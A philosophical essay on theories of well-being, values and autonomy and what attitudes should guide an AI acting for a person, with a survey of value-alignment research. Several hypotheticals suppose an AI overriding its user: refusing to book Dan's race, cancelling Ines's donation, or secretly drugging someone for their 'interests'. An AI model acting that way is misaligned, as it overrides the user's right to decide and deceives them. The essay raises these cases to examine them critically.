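Some philosophers of well-being make values central to what is good for a person. Jason Raibley defends such a theory in "Well-Being and the Priority of Values" (2010). He objects to theories on which people benefit whenever they get what they desire, because these give too much weight to compulsions and addictions. He proposes instead that people do well by realising their values. On this view, an addict who sees no good in a drug does not benefit from the mere fact of getting it, however badly he craves it.

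In "Values, Agency, and Welfare" (2013), Raibley describes the relevant goals, activities and relationships as those with which a person strongly and stably identifies. Watson doesn't require stability, since he asks what someone would say in a cool moment but not whether they would go on saying it. Raibley revises the theory to deal with values that conflict with a person's physical and emotional needs. He argues that consciously held values play only a limited part in human agency and that it is important for them to cohere with a person's drives and emotional responses. Raibley can therefore say that the man who thinks his sexual inclinations are diabolical has a problem even if he lives exactly as he thinks he should.

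Valerie Tiberius goes further in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018). She thinks our lives go well to the extent that we fulfil, over time, the values that are appropriate for us. We value something fully when we have a fairly stable pattern of desires, emotions and judgements in its favour. Values are more appropriate when they suit the person's emotions and desires and when the person can fulfil them together.

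On this view, Marta doesn't fully value either singing or respectability. She loves singing but disapproves of it, and she approves of the tax exam but takes no interest in tax. A good friend might help her find a way of singing that she could be proud of, or ask her why her sisters' opinion matters so much, rather than simply pick the option she approves of. If an AI is to help Marta in the same way, its target can't just be her current values, because part of helping her is making those values fit better with the rest of her. Her emotions and desires would partly set the standard for this improvement, although Watson places many of them outside the valuational system.

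Robert Noggle's "Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good" (1999) starts from desires instead. It keeps the idea that satisfying desires is good for people but limits it to desires that belong to the self. This is very close to the claim that I, the set of attitudes whose satisfaction is good for a person, falls within A, the set that makes acts attributable to them. Whether Noggle's desires are also values in Watson's sense depends on what makes a desire part of the self. A man may have loved trains since he was three without ever judging that a good life contains them. If this love belongs to his self, his self includes more than his values.

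Even if Noggle's limit is correct, belonging to the self may not be enough to make a desire relevant to welfare. The woman who wants a distant forest to survive may have this desire as a central part of her self and still gain nothing if it does. Watson's values raise the same problem more sharply, because they include principles for a defensible life as well as a fulfilling one. For example, a person may judge self-sacrifice best, all things considered, because of what it does for others.

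These theories all concern what matters from the person's own point of view, but they describe different attitudes. Suppose a depressed woman remembers an old friend's birthday. She still judges the friendship worth keeping, and she makes herself send a card, but she feels nothing for her friend and gets no pleasure from writing. On Watson's account, the card expresses her values, so sending it can be entirely her own act, and it seems right to give her credit for it. On Tiberius's account, she doesn't fully value the friendship at the moment, so sending the card may do less for her well-being than it would if she felt some affection.

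Watson's account also requires judgements that some people can't make. According to Oxford University Press's *Gary Watson*, some philosophers worry that it asks too much of children and people with Alzheimer's disease. The account could still be right about free agency, since perhaps small children aren't fully free agents. But things can go well or badly for a two-year-old who has no conception of a good life, so an AI that looked after her would need a target that didn't depend on her considered judgements. The pattern of emotions and desires that Tiberius describes would at least give the AI a starting point.

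### What alignment researchers mean by values

The idea that an AI should serve values instead of preferences has become common in alignment research, partly because researchers worry about how AI systems learn preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a standard model on which the probability that someone chooses an option *c* is

P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)]),

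where E[U(*c*)] is the expected utility of *c* to the person and β measures how reliably they choose the better option. If β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best. Researchers can run the model backwards to estimate utilities from choices.

A smoker may think smoking is worthless but still light up on nine occasions out of ten. With β set to 1, the model implies that smoking has a utility about 2.2 (ln 9) higher for him than abstaining. The model allows for random mistakes, but it treats a steady craving as a preference. In Watson's terms, it infers what the smoker values from what moves him, so it cannot represent the two systems diverging. Watson remarked that whether someone acts on a desire is one measure of its strength, and perhaps a trivial one.

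Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people construct their preferences from reasons, often by applying "thick" evaluative concepts, which describe a thing and assess it at once. Helpfulness, beauty and health are examples. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

1. The person evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept.
2. The person weighs these evaluations against each other, where that is possible.
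3. The person decides, using whatever ranking results.

The second stage may leave some options unranked. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure country with no political freedom may be unable to say that either is better or that the two are equally good. Watson also says that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts they can't resolve. The precise numbers in Omar's case are therefore a best case, and an AI that always produced such numbers would sometimes be making them up.

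But the reasons in this model include more than Watson's values. They include evaluative judgements, intrinsic desires such as the desire to avoid pain, and acts of will such as the intention to pursue a career. The model describes how people decide, and it has no separate category for motives that a person sees no good in. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that an AI should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than simply promote its user's values. They think the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would need to understand what its user values, but the standards of its role would determine how it uses that understanding.

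Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) try more directly to build a target out of values in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*. They start from Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because you cherish it, whereas opening hours are just a condition for eating there.

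Moral Graph Elicitation begins with an interview. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks what a participant thinks ChatGPT should consider when it answers a difficult question. If the participant replies with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asks about real choices they have made, or about people they admire, and what they or those people paid attention to. It checks that these things matter to the participant in themselves and writes them up as a "values card", which the participant can edit. This approach treats honesty as several values. One card may be about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, and another about saying what feels true even when it is risky.

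The chatbot's interviews produce separate cards, which then have to be compared. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from living by one value to living by another, and participants say whether the person became wiser. When most agree that the person did, the researchers add an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one, for the kind of situation in question. The values and arrows form the "moral graph". To find the leading values, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm that counts indirect comparisons. If participants think A is wiser than B and D is wiser than A, the vote for A over B also helps D.

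Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons of the January 6th rioters. About 97% of participants arrived at a values card, and the median participant took 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly in the graph.

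These figures show that people liked the process and recognised themselves in the cards, but not that the cards would guide an AI well, as the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. GPT-4's biases may also have affected the wording of the cards and the stories that persuaded people. Another result is suggestive but rests on few cases. A card called "Informed Autonomy" rose in the ranking as the researchers added more comparisons, and it was the most common card among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. There were 60 such conversations, and about 13 of them (22%) produced that card.

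Klingefjord and colleagues are closer to Watson than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are, because they look for what people think worth upholding. Their questions about slogans serve a purpose like that of Watson's cool moment, since they separate what someone has learned to say from what they judge important. But a values card lists things to pay attention to, whereas a Watsonian valuational system produces a judgment about what to do. The moral graph ranks values by what most participants agree is wiser, which may differ from how any one participant would rank them.

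The participants were also describing how a chatbot should advise other people. A woman may think that an adviser should help a teenager find older people with more experience, without wanting the same help herself. The moral graph is therefore a proposal about how an AI should treat people in general. It doesn't specify T, the attitudes that should direct an AI acting for a particular person. Interviewing her about her own life could produce something closer to Watson's values, and the card format would allow this.

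Some of the same researchers wrote a successor paper with a larger group, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025). They argue for "thick models of value", which would have enough structure to distinguish values from addictions, passing fads and social pressure. They observe that when someone puts a career before relationships, a record of their preferences looks the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. They also think higher-order preferences don't solve the problem, because a designer can't say which corrections to people's preferences are right without assumptions about authenticity and human flourishing that preferences don't supply.

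Watson makes much the same complaint against Frankfurt, and Marta and her colleague illustrate it. However, a structured format may not catch every case. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a value could be a criterion of choice that is part of living well, which would rule out "acquiring wealth" when the person wants wealth only for other ends. But someone under social pressure can sincerely describe respectability as part of living well, and respectability would then pass the test. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

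Asking people to name their values also gives an AI very little guidance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed descriptions of how an AI should behave, written by 1,500 people from 75 countries. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them requested, at 49%, and they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. The answers averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what came to mind first, so they differ from the considered judgements that Watson meant. They were also difficult to classify. Two people who independently coded the same sample reached an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

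Other researchers think that even a person's considered values are the wrong target. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, point out that people say they value honesty in an AI but reward agreement when they rate its answers. What these people value clearly differs from what motivates them, which supports following their values. But Kazeev and Phan would have developers train AI for competence within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow differences in values only within those constraints. They defend the constraints as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. The constraints would still apply to someone who, after careful reflection, values getting jobs for his cousins through bribery. Like the protection of the rival in the earlier example, they limit what an AI may do for anyone, but don't settle which permissible things are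 worth doing for a particular person.

### Embracing what one does not judge best

In "Free Action and Free Will" (1987), Watson concedes that his earlier account has a weakness, because people can fully embrace a course of action that they don't judge best. For example, they may do something because it is fun or thrilling and feel no compunction about it. He also admits that his earlier essay treated valuing something and judging it good as the same thing, although a person can judge something to be valuable without caring about it.

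Suppose Dan has one free Sunday before his tax return is due. He judges that, all things considered, it would be best to finish the return, but he goes motorcycle racing because he loves it. He isn't overcome by a craving, he doesn't wish he were someone who would stay at home, and he won't feel guilty on Monday. The racing is attributable to him if anything he does is. But it didn't come from his judgement of what was best, so that judgement can't be what makes an act attributable to him.

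One could defend the 1975 account by saying that Dan must see some good in racing. Many philosophers accept what Tenenbaum's *The Guise of the Good* calls the "guise of the good" thesis, that anyone who does something intentionally takes doing it to be good. Kirwin's *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action* (2023) explains that most defenders hold a weaker version than Plato's. Dan easily fits this weaker version, which requires the agent to see some good in the act, such as a moment's pleasure, but allows him to think the reasons against it are far stronger.

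If the thesis is true, the kleptomaniac also sees some good in stealing, because he steals intentionally. In that case, seeing some good in an act can't distinguish acts a person embraces from acts they are driven to. The thesis is also controversial. Chislenko's *Intention and Normative Belief* begins from the obvious difficulty that people can be perverse, self-destructive or at odds with their own better judgement. Watson's examples of the mother and the squash player are counterexamples to some defenders' stronger claim that every desire presents its object as good.

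Another reply is to change what counts as valuing. Dan has cared about racing for years and is glad that he does, so on a theory like Tiberius's, racing may well be one of his values. His values could then once again explain why the racing is his own, and racing would plausibly be part of his good. But Watson's notion was attractive as a target partly because Dan's judgement that the return is more important settled which activity an AI should help with. If his values favour both racing and finishing the return, that judgement no longer automatically settles the question. The AI would need to know how much weight to give to his judgements and how much to what he loves.

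A defender of values could also accept the separation claim and say that judgements of worth should direct an AI even though they don't settle which acts are someone's own. This works reasonably well when the AI has to plan ahead. If Dan asks it on Monday to organise his week without further instructions, it makes sense to keep Sunday free for his tax return, because that is what he thinks best. The view works much less well if he tells the AI on Sunday morning to book him a place in the race. If the AI refuses because he thinks the tax return is more important, it is right about his values, but he can still reasonably tell it that the decision is his.

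## The view that a person's interests rest on other attitudes

Dan went racing although he judged it would be better to finish his tax return. But even people who do what they judge best may make choices that are bad for them. Chris Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who says that love of truthfulness or human dignity may lead someone to tell the truth, or refuse to abase herself, even when this is very bad for her and benefits no one else.

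Suppose Nadia's manager will keep her on only if she signs a grovelling apology for something she didn't do. Nadia knows the apology would go into a file that nobody would ever open, but she refuses to sign. She loses a job she loves and never regrets her choice. Her refusal shows what she stands for about as clearly as any act could. If Adams is right, refusing may still have been worse for her than signing.

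### Idealistic desires and self-sacrifice

Adams calls desires like Nadia's "idealistic". They resemble altruistic desires, which can lead people to give up their own good for someone else's, but an idealistic desire need not help anybody. With either kind of desire, what a person would prefer on the whole may not be what is best for her, even if she has full knowledge. Railton's account faces this problem too, because Nadia's fully informed counterpart may share her ideals and want her to want to refuse.

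Mark Overvold used self-sacrifice to argue against theories on which people are better off when they get what they want. As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, an act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, informed, and not in the agent's best interest. But a voluntary act is what the agent most wants to do, and if it is also informed, these theories imply that it is in her best interest. Self-sacrifice would then be impossible, which is absurd. The unity claim faces a similar threat, because if a person's good were whatever she stood for most firmly, nobody could give up their own good for what they stood for.

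Desire theorists have resisted this argument. Heathwood, in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, argues that a theory can count every desire and still leave room for self-sacrifice if it evaluates outcomes by how much satisfaction and frustration they contain for the person, not just by which one she prefers. Suppose you divert a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto yourself. You get the outcome you most want, but you never satisfy the desires you would have satisfied had you lived. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, instead denies that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If they don't, someone can voluntarily act on a weaker desire and leave a stronger one unsatisfied.

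### Two senses of wanting the last slice

Heathwood's point about future desires doesn't account for smaller sacrifices. In another of his examples, you and a good friend have one slice of pizza left, and you both long for it. You lie and say you're full. Your craving lasts all evening, but you wouldn't change your choice, because you think it was right and selfless. Eating the slice would have had no bad effects, and you will have just as many other satisfactions either way. You got what you most wanted, and you still prefer it. Yet it seems plain that you acted against your own interest for your friend's sake.

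Heathwood's solution is that "want" has two senses. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing for a walk after a morning's work. A note arrives from an acquaintance in a deep depression, and Gosling goes to see him with a sinking heart. Gosling chooses the visit freely, so in one sense it is what he most wants to do, though in another sense he doesn't want to go at all.

A behavioural desire is a state that disposes a person to try to bring something about. Anyone who does something voluntarily wants to do it in this sense. Hypothetical choices determine how strong these desires are. The option you would choose is the one you want most, and the one you would choose if that were unavailable comes next. This ranks the options but may not show how much more you want one than another.

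A genuine-attraction desire is a desire for something that appeals to you. You are at least somewhat enthusiastic about it, and you tend to view the prospect with pleasure. The strength of the desire is how much the thing appeals to you, so you can voluntarily do something you have no desire, in this sense, to do. Besides bodily appetites, these desires include attractions to things like getting a job or seeing your candidate win an election.

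Heathwood thinks only genuine-attraction desires are relevant to welfare. He finds support in Railton's idea that a person's good must have some connection with what that person would find compelling or attractive. A mere disposition to pursue something doesn't supply that connection.

In the pizza case, the slice appeals to you, but your friend having it does not. The following numbers are invented. Attraction and endorsement are each scored from 0 to 10, while choice only ranks the outcomes. Endorsement is how firmly you stand behind an outcome.

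| | You eat the slice | Your friend eats it |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | 8 | 0 |
| Choice | second | first |
| Endorsement | 2 | 9 |

An AI that served your interests, as Heathwood understands them, would give you the slice of pizza, while one that served your endorsed values would give it to your friend. An AI that learned from your choices would also give it to your friend, but if it treated those choices as evidence of what benefits you, it would wrongly conclude that you were better off without it.

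This difference comes from how the AIs treat your wish to be generous. The friend's own claim to the slice doesn't explain it, because T is the set of attitudes that should direct an AI as far as you alone are concerned, and so leaves out other people's claims.

Ines gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity because she thinks she ought to. She takes no pleasure in it, and she would love to spend the money on sailing. An AI that managed her accounts and served only her interests would have a reason to cancel the donation and book a sailing course. Ines could fairly complain that she never asked it to make her selfish. Heathwood's theory doesn't imply that the AI should cancel the donation, because it is only about what is good for her. But if he is right about welfare, an AI that respected her decision to give would sometimes have to act against her interests.

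### The smoker and the addict

Heathwood also describes a smoker who resolves to quit. For a month, the man craves cigarettes almost constantly, but he also wants not to smoke, because he knows cigarettes cause cancer, and he resists every time. In the behavioural sense, he got what he most wanted at every moment, so a theory based on behavioural desires seems to imply that the month went well for him. But he would say it was a rough month that he never wanted to repeat.

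If only attraction matters, the man is right. Not smoking held no appeal for him, and he kept frustrating his attraction to cigarettes. Quitting may still have been good for him overall, because cancer would later have frustrated many of his desires and kept him from satisfying others. To separate the month from its later benefits, Heathwood imagines that the man dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm when the month ends. In that case, he would have been better off smoking.

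An AI that served the man's interests would normally help him quit smoking, and so would one that served his endorsed values, but for different reasons. If the first AI knew that he had a month to live, it would stop helping him quit. The second might continue if he cared about self-command and wanted to die a non-smoker. Similarly, on Heathwood's theory, whether the drug is bad for Frankfurt's unwilling addict depends on whether it appeals to him and what it does to the rest of his life, and the fact that he disowns the craving doesn't settle either question.

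Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes an addiction with almost none of the usual bad effects. In his example, he injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, but it would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. He gives you ample supplies, so you can always satisfy it in time. The injections and their after-effects aren't pleasant or painful. You would rather not be addicted, but this preference is weaker than your morning desires. A theory that adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones implies that Parfit has made your life better, which he finds implausible.

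We could try to avoid this result by ignoring any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this idea because of what it implies about pain. Someone in great pain intensely desires not to be in that state, and she would prefer not to have this desire, because the state wouldn't be painful if she didn't dislike it. If we ignored the desire, we would have to say that her pain couldn't be bad for her.

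This objection works against a filter based on second-order desires but is weaker against one based on Frankfurt's second-order volitions. The woman would rather not have a desire for relief, but given that she has it, she may well want it to move her to take a painkiller. However, a filter based on volitions would ignore everything that Frankfurt's wantons want. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood points out that not all animals, or people who live in the moment and never consider their own desires, have worthless lives.

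Parfit prefers to count only "global" preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, becoming addicted is bad for you if you would prefer a life without the addiction. But people who live in the moment may not have global preferences.

Heathwood instead asks whether the injections appeal to the addict. As Parfit describes the case, they probably don't. The addict is then like a man imagined by the philosopher Warren Quinn, who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees but has no interest in doing so. Neither man benefits from getting what he is disposed to pursue.

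But if the injections do appeal to the addict and really have no bad effects, Heathwood concludes that they are good for him even if he wishes he weren't addicted. Heathwood thinks the word "addiction" prejudices us, because the case is more like introducing someone to a new food that they come to love. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, he also doubts that Parfit's case is possible if the addict's desire is more than behavioural. It is hard to imagine someone strongly wanting an injection, and still wanting it while he knows he is getting it, but getting no pleasure from it.

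He compares the addict to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy. Losing the aversion would be best for this person, but if they can't, they are better off enjoying the pleasures and putting up with a weaker frustration.

Heathwood explicitly counts both first-order and second-order desires, whether or not they are autonomous. A person's wish to be rid of a desire is therefore another desire that can be satisfied or frustrated, and it doesn't stop the unwanted desire from counting. This makes the case of Marta, the bookkeeper who is ashamed of loving to sing, much easier to deal with. Singing appeals to her and studying tax does not. Her sisters' scorn also counts, because she is averse to it, but only as much as it bothers her.

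In these cases, the attitudes that make acts attributable to a person differ from those whose satisfaction is good for that person. Ines's principle about giving makes acts attributable to her, but satisfying it does not itself benefit her. Satisfying an attraction to innocent pleasures that someone sincerely condemns does benefit that person, but on Frankfurt's or Watson's theory the attraction does not make acts attributable to them. So even if Heathwood's theory is right, endorsement is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attitude to matter to welfare.

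Someone to whom nothing appeals is a harder case for Heathwood. He imagines a being that plays chess to win but feels no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing. He concludes that neither winning nor anything else would benefit it. That is plausible for a chess-playing machine, but it is troubling to say that nothing is good for a severely depressed woman. It is also unclear why her depression should be bad for her if she has no attractions for it to frustrate. Mariqueo-Russell thinks desire theories in general can answer a similar objection. He suggests that people have standing desires and aversions about how they feel. An aversion to misery could then explain why depression is bad for her even when nothing excites her. Heathwood can also count the attractions she would have had, and satisfied, if she had been well.

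His theory has a more surprising consequence for an AI that could change what people want. In *An Opinionated Guide*, Heathwood imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new life in a city you don't like, with a career that doesn't interest you and friends you don't want to meet. You could never see your family or your present friends again. But a drug would gradually make you want this life and stop missing your old one, and you would satisfy far more desires than if you stayed. Heathwood thinks you would be better off in the new life, but he says he would turn it down and doesn't think this would be irrational.

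An AI that served only your interests would have a reason to press you to accept the drug, or even to give it to you secretly if nothing else in its design prevented this. If you can reasonably refuse the better life, what an AI should do for you can differ from what would be best for you.

### Hedonism and objective lists

Hedonists believe that a person's life goes better the happier it is, or the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. Parfit retells a story about Sigmund Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be euphoric and confused. This refusal expressed what Freud stood for, but a straightforward hedonist must say that, at least while the choice lasted, euphoria would have been better for him.

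Parfit prefers a version of hedonism that compares experiences by how much the person wants them. On this view, Freud was better off thinking in torment because he preferred it. This brings Freud's interests closer to his values, but only where those values concern his own experience. If Nadia cares about keeping her dignity, and not just about how keeping it feels, the theory leaves out part of what she cares about.

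Objective-list theorists believe that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. He discusses a man, first imagined by John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass on different lawns, even though he knows he could make important discoveries in mathematics instead. Even if the man wholeheartedly stands behind this choice, an objective-list theorist can say that mathematics would be better for him. On this view, an AI that served his interests would sometimes have to work against his considered plans for his life.

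Objective-list theories therefore leave I empty or nearly empty, as hedonism normally does. Hedonists who define pleasure as an experience that a person wants while having it come closer to a desire theory. Even on that definition, the person need not approve of wanting it.

Some philosophers combine the two approaches. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* defends the view that something like health or friendship is part of a person's welfare only if it is objectively good and she wants it. Requiring the desire answers the complaint that objective lists count things as good for people who don't care about them. But the theory doesn't require her to endorse the desire or to have an ideal that she would defend.

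An objective-list theorist could add that anyone who knew all the relevant facts would want exactly the things on the list. People's informed preferences would then match their interests, but, as on Railton's account, those preferences wouldn't be what made things good for them. Parfit points out that an objective-list theorist thinks people want not to be deceived because deception is bad for them, whereas a desire theorist thinks deception is bad for them because they don't want to be deceived.

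### Replies in defence of unity

A defender of unity can reply that these cases leave out how bad it is to betray one's values. If Nadia had signed the apology, she might have felt ashamed every time she sat down at her desk. Heathwood accepts that this matters, because guilt and shame consist partly of a genuine aversion to what one has done. He also accepts that sympathy for a friend can make the friend's pleasure attractive, and that thinking it wrong to take something can make that thing less appealing.

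Suppose that, in a new version of the pizza case, eating the slice has an appeal of only 3, because it now seems a bit shabby. Your friend's enjoyment has an appeal of 4, and you would feel guilt of strength 2 if you ate the slice. These numbers are also invented. If we add satisfactions and subtract frustrations, the totals are

eating it: 3 − 4 − 2 = −3

giving it away: 4 − 3 = 1.

Giving the slice away is now better for you, and Heathwood thinks this is the right result. But your values affect your welfare here only by leading you to find some things attractive or repellent. If Nadia had signed the apology and never felt ashamed, Heathwood's theory would give no reason to think that betraying her ideal was bad for her in itself. The appeal to guilt shows that interests and values overlap, but not that they rest on the same attitudes.

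To get more than overlap, a defender has to say that betraying one's values is harmful even to someone who never minds. Tiberius's value-fulfilment theory could support this. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, she explains that people fulfil their values by living up to their own standards of success. Nadia would fall short of her own standard by signing, whatever she felt later. But a defender would still have to explain why this was bad for her, and not only a failure to do what she thought right. L. W. Sumner's requirement that a person's well-being must depend on "your own concerns", which Raibley quotes in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, doesn't settle this, because Nadia's dignity and her job were both among her concerns.

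Another reply concerns people who love their ideals. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century moral philosopher, considered only what a person desires for himself when he discussed this kind of theory. Heathwood thinks such restrictions leave out too much, and he doesn't exclude desires just because they are about other people or come from moral beliefs. A football fan may want her team to win as much as she wants anything in her own life, and a win seems good for her. Someone who cares passionately about justice can likewise benefit when justice is done.

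This concession matters because many people care warmly about what they stand for. But suppose Ines's brother gives the same amount to the same charity, for the same reasons, and delights in it. Both donations are attributable to the people who make them, and if anything we might give Ines more credit because she finds it harder. On Heathwood's theory, only her brother benefits directly from giving. His warmth explains the difference, since he endorses the principle no more firmly than she does. Adams (1997) likewise thinks that people can hardly live happily without strong desires for things other than their own happiness, and that the good of others is an especially suitable object for such desires. But he denies that this guarantees harmony between self-love and benevolence for everyone. At most, it gives us reason to hope that people can change so that the two are in harmony for them.

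A value-fulfilment theorist can also redescribe self-sacrifice as giving up some values for others. Nadia values her dignity, her work and the company of her colleagues. Suppose that keeping her dignity would contribute 10 to her value fulfilment, keeping her work 6, and staying with her colleagues 5. Her total would be 10 if she refuses to sign and 11 if she signs. She may still judge it best to refuse, because she doesn't think she should trade her dignity for a greater total. The theory can therefore explain how her refusal is a sacrifice while basing her interests only on her values.

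Of the three replies, this one comes closest to restoring unity, because acts can express all the attitudes that determine Nadia's good. But people like Ines are a problem for it. If her principle counts in full even though she feels no warmth for it, the theorist must say that her donation is good for her in itself, which is hard to believe. If the principle counts for less, as Tiberius's account of full valuing suggests, her donation is like the depressed woman's birthday card, and A and I differ again.

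Even if a defender solved this problem, Nadia's values wouldn't determine what an AI should do for her. According to the University of Kansas' *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, Raibley and Tiberius now propose that the most basic part of well-being is having values and realising them through one's own agency. If they are right, an AI might sometimes do Nadia more good by leaving her to act than by getting the result for her. And if she asked it to send her refusal, it would still have to choose between following her decision and pursuing the higher total she could get by signing.

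## The view that authority comes from a person's right to decide

Nadia asks her AI to send the refusal, and Dan tells his to book him a place in the race. Both could defend the request by saying "It's my decision", meaning that the choice is theirs to make and that anyone acting for them should follow it. Neither would be claiming that the choice is good for them, and Dan wouldn't even be claiming that it is the best one.

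If this view is right, an attitude belongs to T, the set of attitudes that should direct an AI acting for someone, because the person decides to act on it. The person need not endorse the attitude, and satisfying it need not be good for them. T could therefore include a craving but leave out a cherished ideal that the person never decided to act on.

### Two senses of authority

Philosophers of action also use the word "authority", but often in a different sense. Michael Bratman, known for his work on intention and planning, asks which of a person's attitudes have the authority to speak for that person within their own psychology. He gives plans and policies a central place in his answer because they unify a person's life over time.

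Suppose Priya has a policy of never lending money to her brother, because he gambles. She adopted it after long thought, and it guides how she handles his phone calls and excuses. On a view like Bratman's, the policy represents where she stands in a way that passing pity does not. One afternoon she feels sorry for him and tells her bank to send him £500. The bank should send it. Her husband may know that the payment goes against her policy, but that doesn't give him the right to cancel it.

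The policy has authority over Priya's pity, and Priya has authority over her bank. An argument can easily slide from one kind of authority to the other:

1. Someone acting for Priya should do what she decides.
2. What Priya really decides is whatever the attitudes that speak for her support.
3. So someone acting for Priya should do whatever those attitudes support.

Premise 1 is plausible if deciding is something Priya does, such as giving an instruction. Premise 2 is plausible only if "what Priya really decides" means whatever best fits her settled attitudes. No single meaning of "decides" makes both premises true. The conclusion would also allow the bank to stop the payment and tell Priya that it was carrying out her decision.

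Radoilska's *Autonomy and Responsibility* (2022) quotes a similar warning from Arpaly (2002). Arpaly thought that when philosophers ask whether someone is autonomous in order to find out whether she is morally responsible, they tend to equivocate or rely on intuitions about the wrong sense of "autonomous". An AI designer who asks which attitudes have authority runs the same risk.

Authority over other people also has no effect until it is exercised. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes consent as the exercise of a power to change what others may do. If you tell a neighbour he can park in your drive, you exercise that power, and he may park there. If he never asked, you haven't exercised it, even if you would have agreed. Enoch compares this to being thirsty, when it doesn't help that there would have been water in other circumstances. Priya's policy,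 by contrast, represents where she stands even while she is asleep.

### What a competent patient may refuse

An unwilling addict is in hospital with a badly infected arm. He refuses surgery because he wants to leave and buy the drug, and he hates that this is his reason. On Frankfurt's account, the desire behind his refusal is not truly his own. But he understands the infection, knows he could lose the arm, can reason about the risk and clearly says no. He therefore meets the four clinical criteria for competence that Arpaly cites, and the doctors may not operate.

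Arpaly observes that the criteria typically exclude children and people who are psychotic, severely manic or depressed, or extremely forgetful. Theories of identification pay little attention to these groups and concentrate on addicts, compulsives and people torn by inner conflict, whom the criteria often allow to decide for themselves.

A defender of identification could reply that competence is a rough public substitute for identification, because doctors can't inspect a patient's higher-order desires. Arpaly thinks this reply would need an argument, since there is a simpler explanation. The criteria for competence may just pick out people with certain cognitive limitations, without reflecting anything deeper about the structure of the will. She allows that a theory of autonomy that stresses reflection might help explain why the ability to reason matters. But a man's terror of needles might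 stop him from thinking about what his doctors tell him. He would fail the criteria because he can't reason about the treatment, even if he were proud of his terror.

The law can be even more permissive. Radoilska quotes a 1997 UK ruling, *Re MB*, that a competent patient may refuse treatment "for any reason, rational or irrational, or for no reason at all". She explains that patients must have the capacity to reason but don't have to use it on any particular occasion. They also don't have to explain themselves, because on this view people needn't account to anyone for autonomous choices that concern only themselves. In this respect, a right to decide is nearly the opposite of responsibility, since holding someone responsible for an act often means asking her to answer for it.

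Doctors also speak of increasing a patient's autonomy by giving her information. Arpaly agrees that they should usually provide it, but she doubts that any theory of identification explains why. Columbus was badly informed when he decided to sail west, but the decision could still be fully his own. Similarly, an AI should tell Omar about the rents across town before he decides about his bakery, but not in order to make the decision his own.

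A patient's right covers only refusals, whereas Priya is asking her bank to act. But she could carry £500 to her brother herself, and it would be strange if she lost that right by asking her bank to send the money. Her right doesn't oblige every possible helper to take part. A friend might decline to deliver the money because he thinks it will end up in a casino, but her right does mean that he can't take it and put it in her pension instead.

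### Responsible people who don't run their own lives

In *The misguided marriage of responsibility and autonomy*, Oshana (2002) argues that philosophers often confuse being an autonomous person with acting autonomously on one occasion. Acting autonomously is closely tied to being responsible for what one does, so they assume that being an autonomous person is too. She thinks responsibility requires "thick" rationality, which involves meeting standards that don't depend on what one happens to want or value, while being an autonomous person requires only "thin" rationality, which is skill in finding means to one's ends.

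Radoilska quotes Oshana's example of a submissive person. He follows other people's lead, so he doesn't govern his own life, but he can still take part in society and understand moral criticism. Oshana concludes that he is responsible without being autonomous.

Suppose the leader of Tom's religious community chooses his job, his flat and his friends, and Tom instructs an AI to transfer his savings to the community. We can praise or criticise him for the gift. But if the right to decide belongs only to people who run their own lives, the AI has no duty to defer to him. If that right requires only that he meet something like the clinical criteria, the AI probably does have that duty. Oshana's distinction shows why finding Tom responsible for the gift wouldn't settle what his AI should do, but it leaves open which standard is correct.

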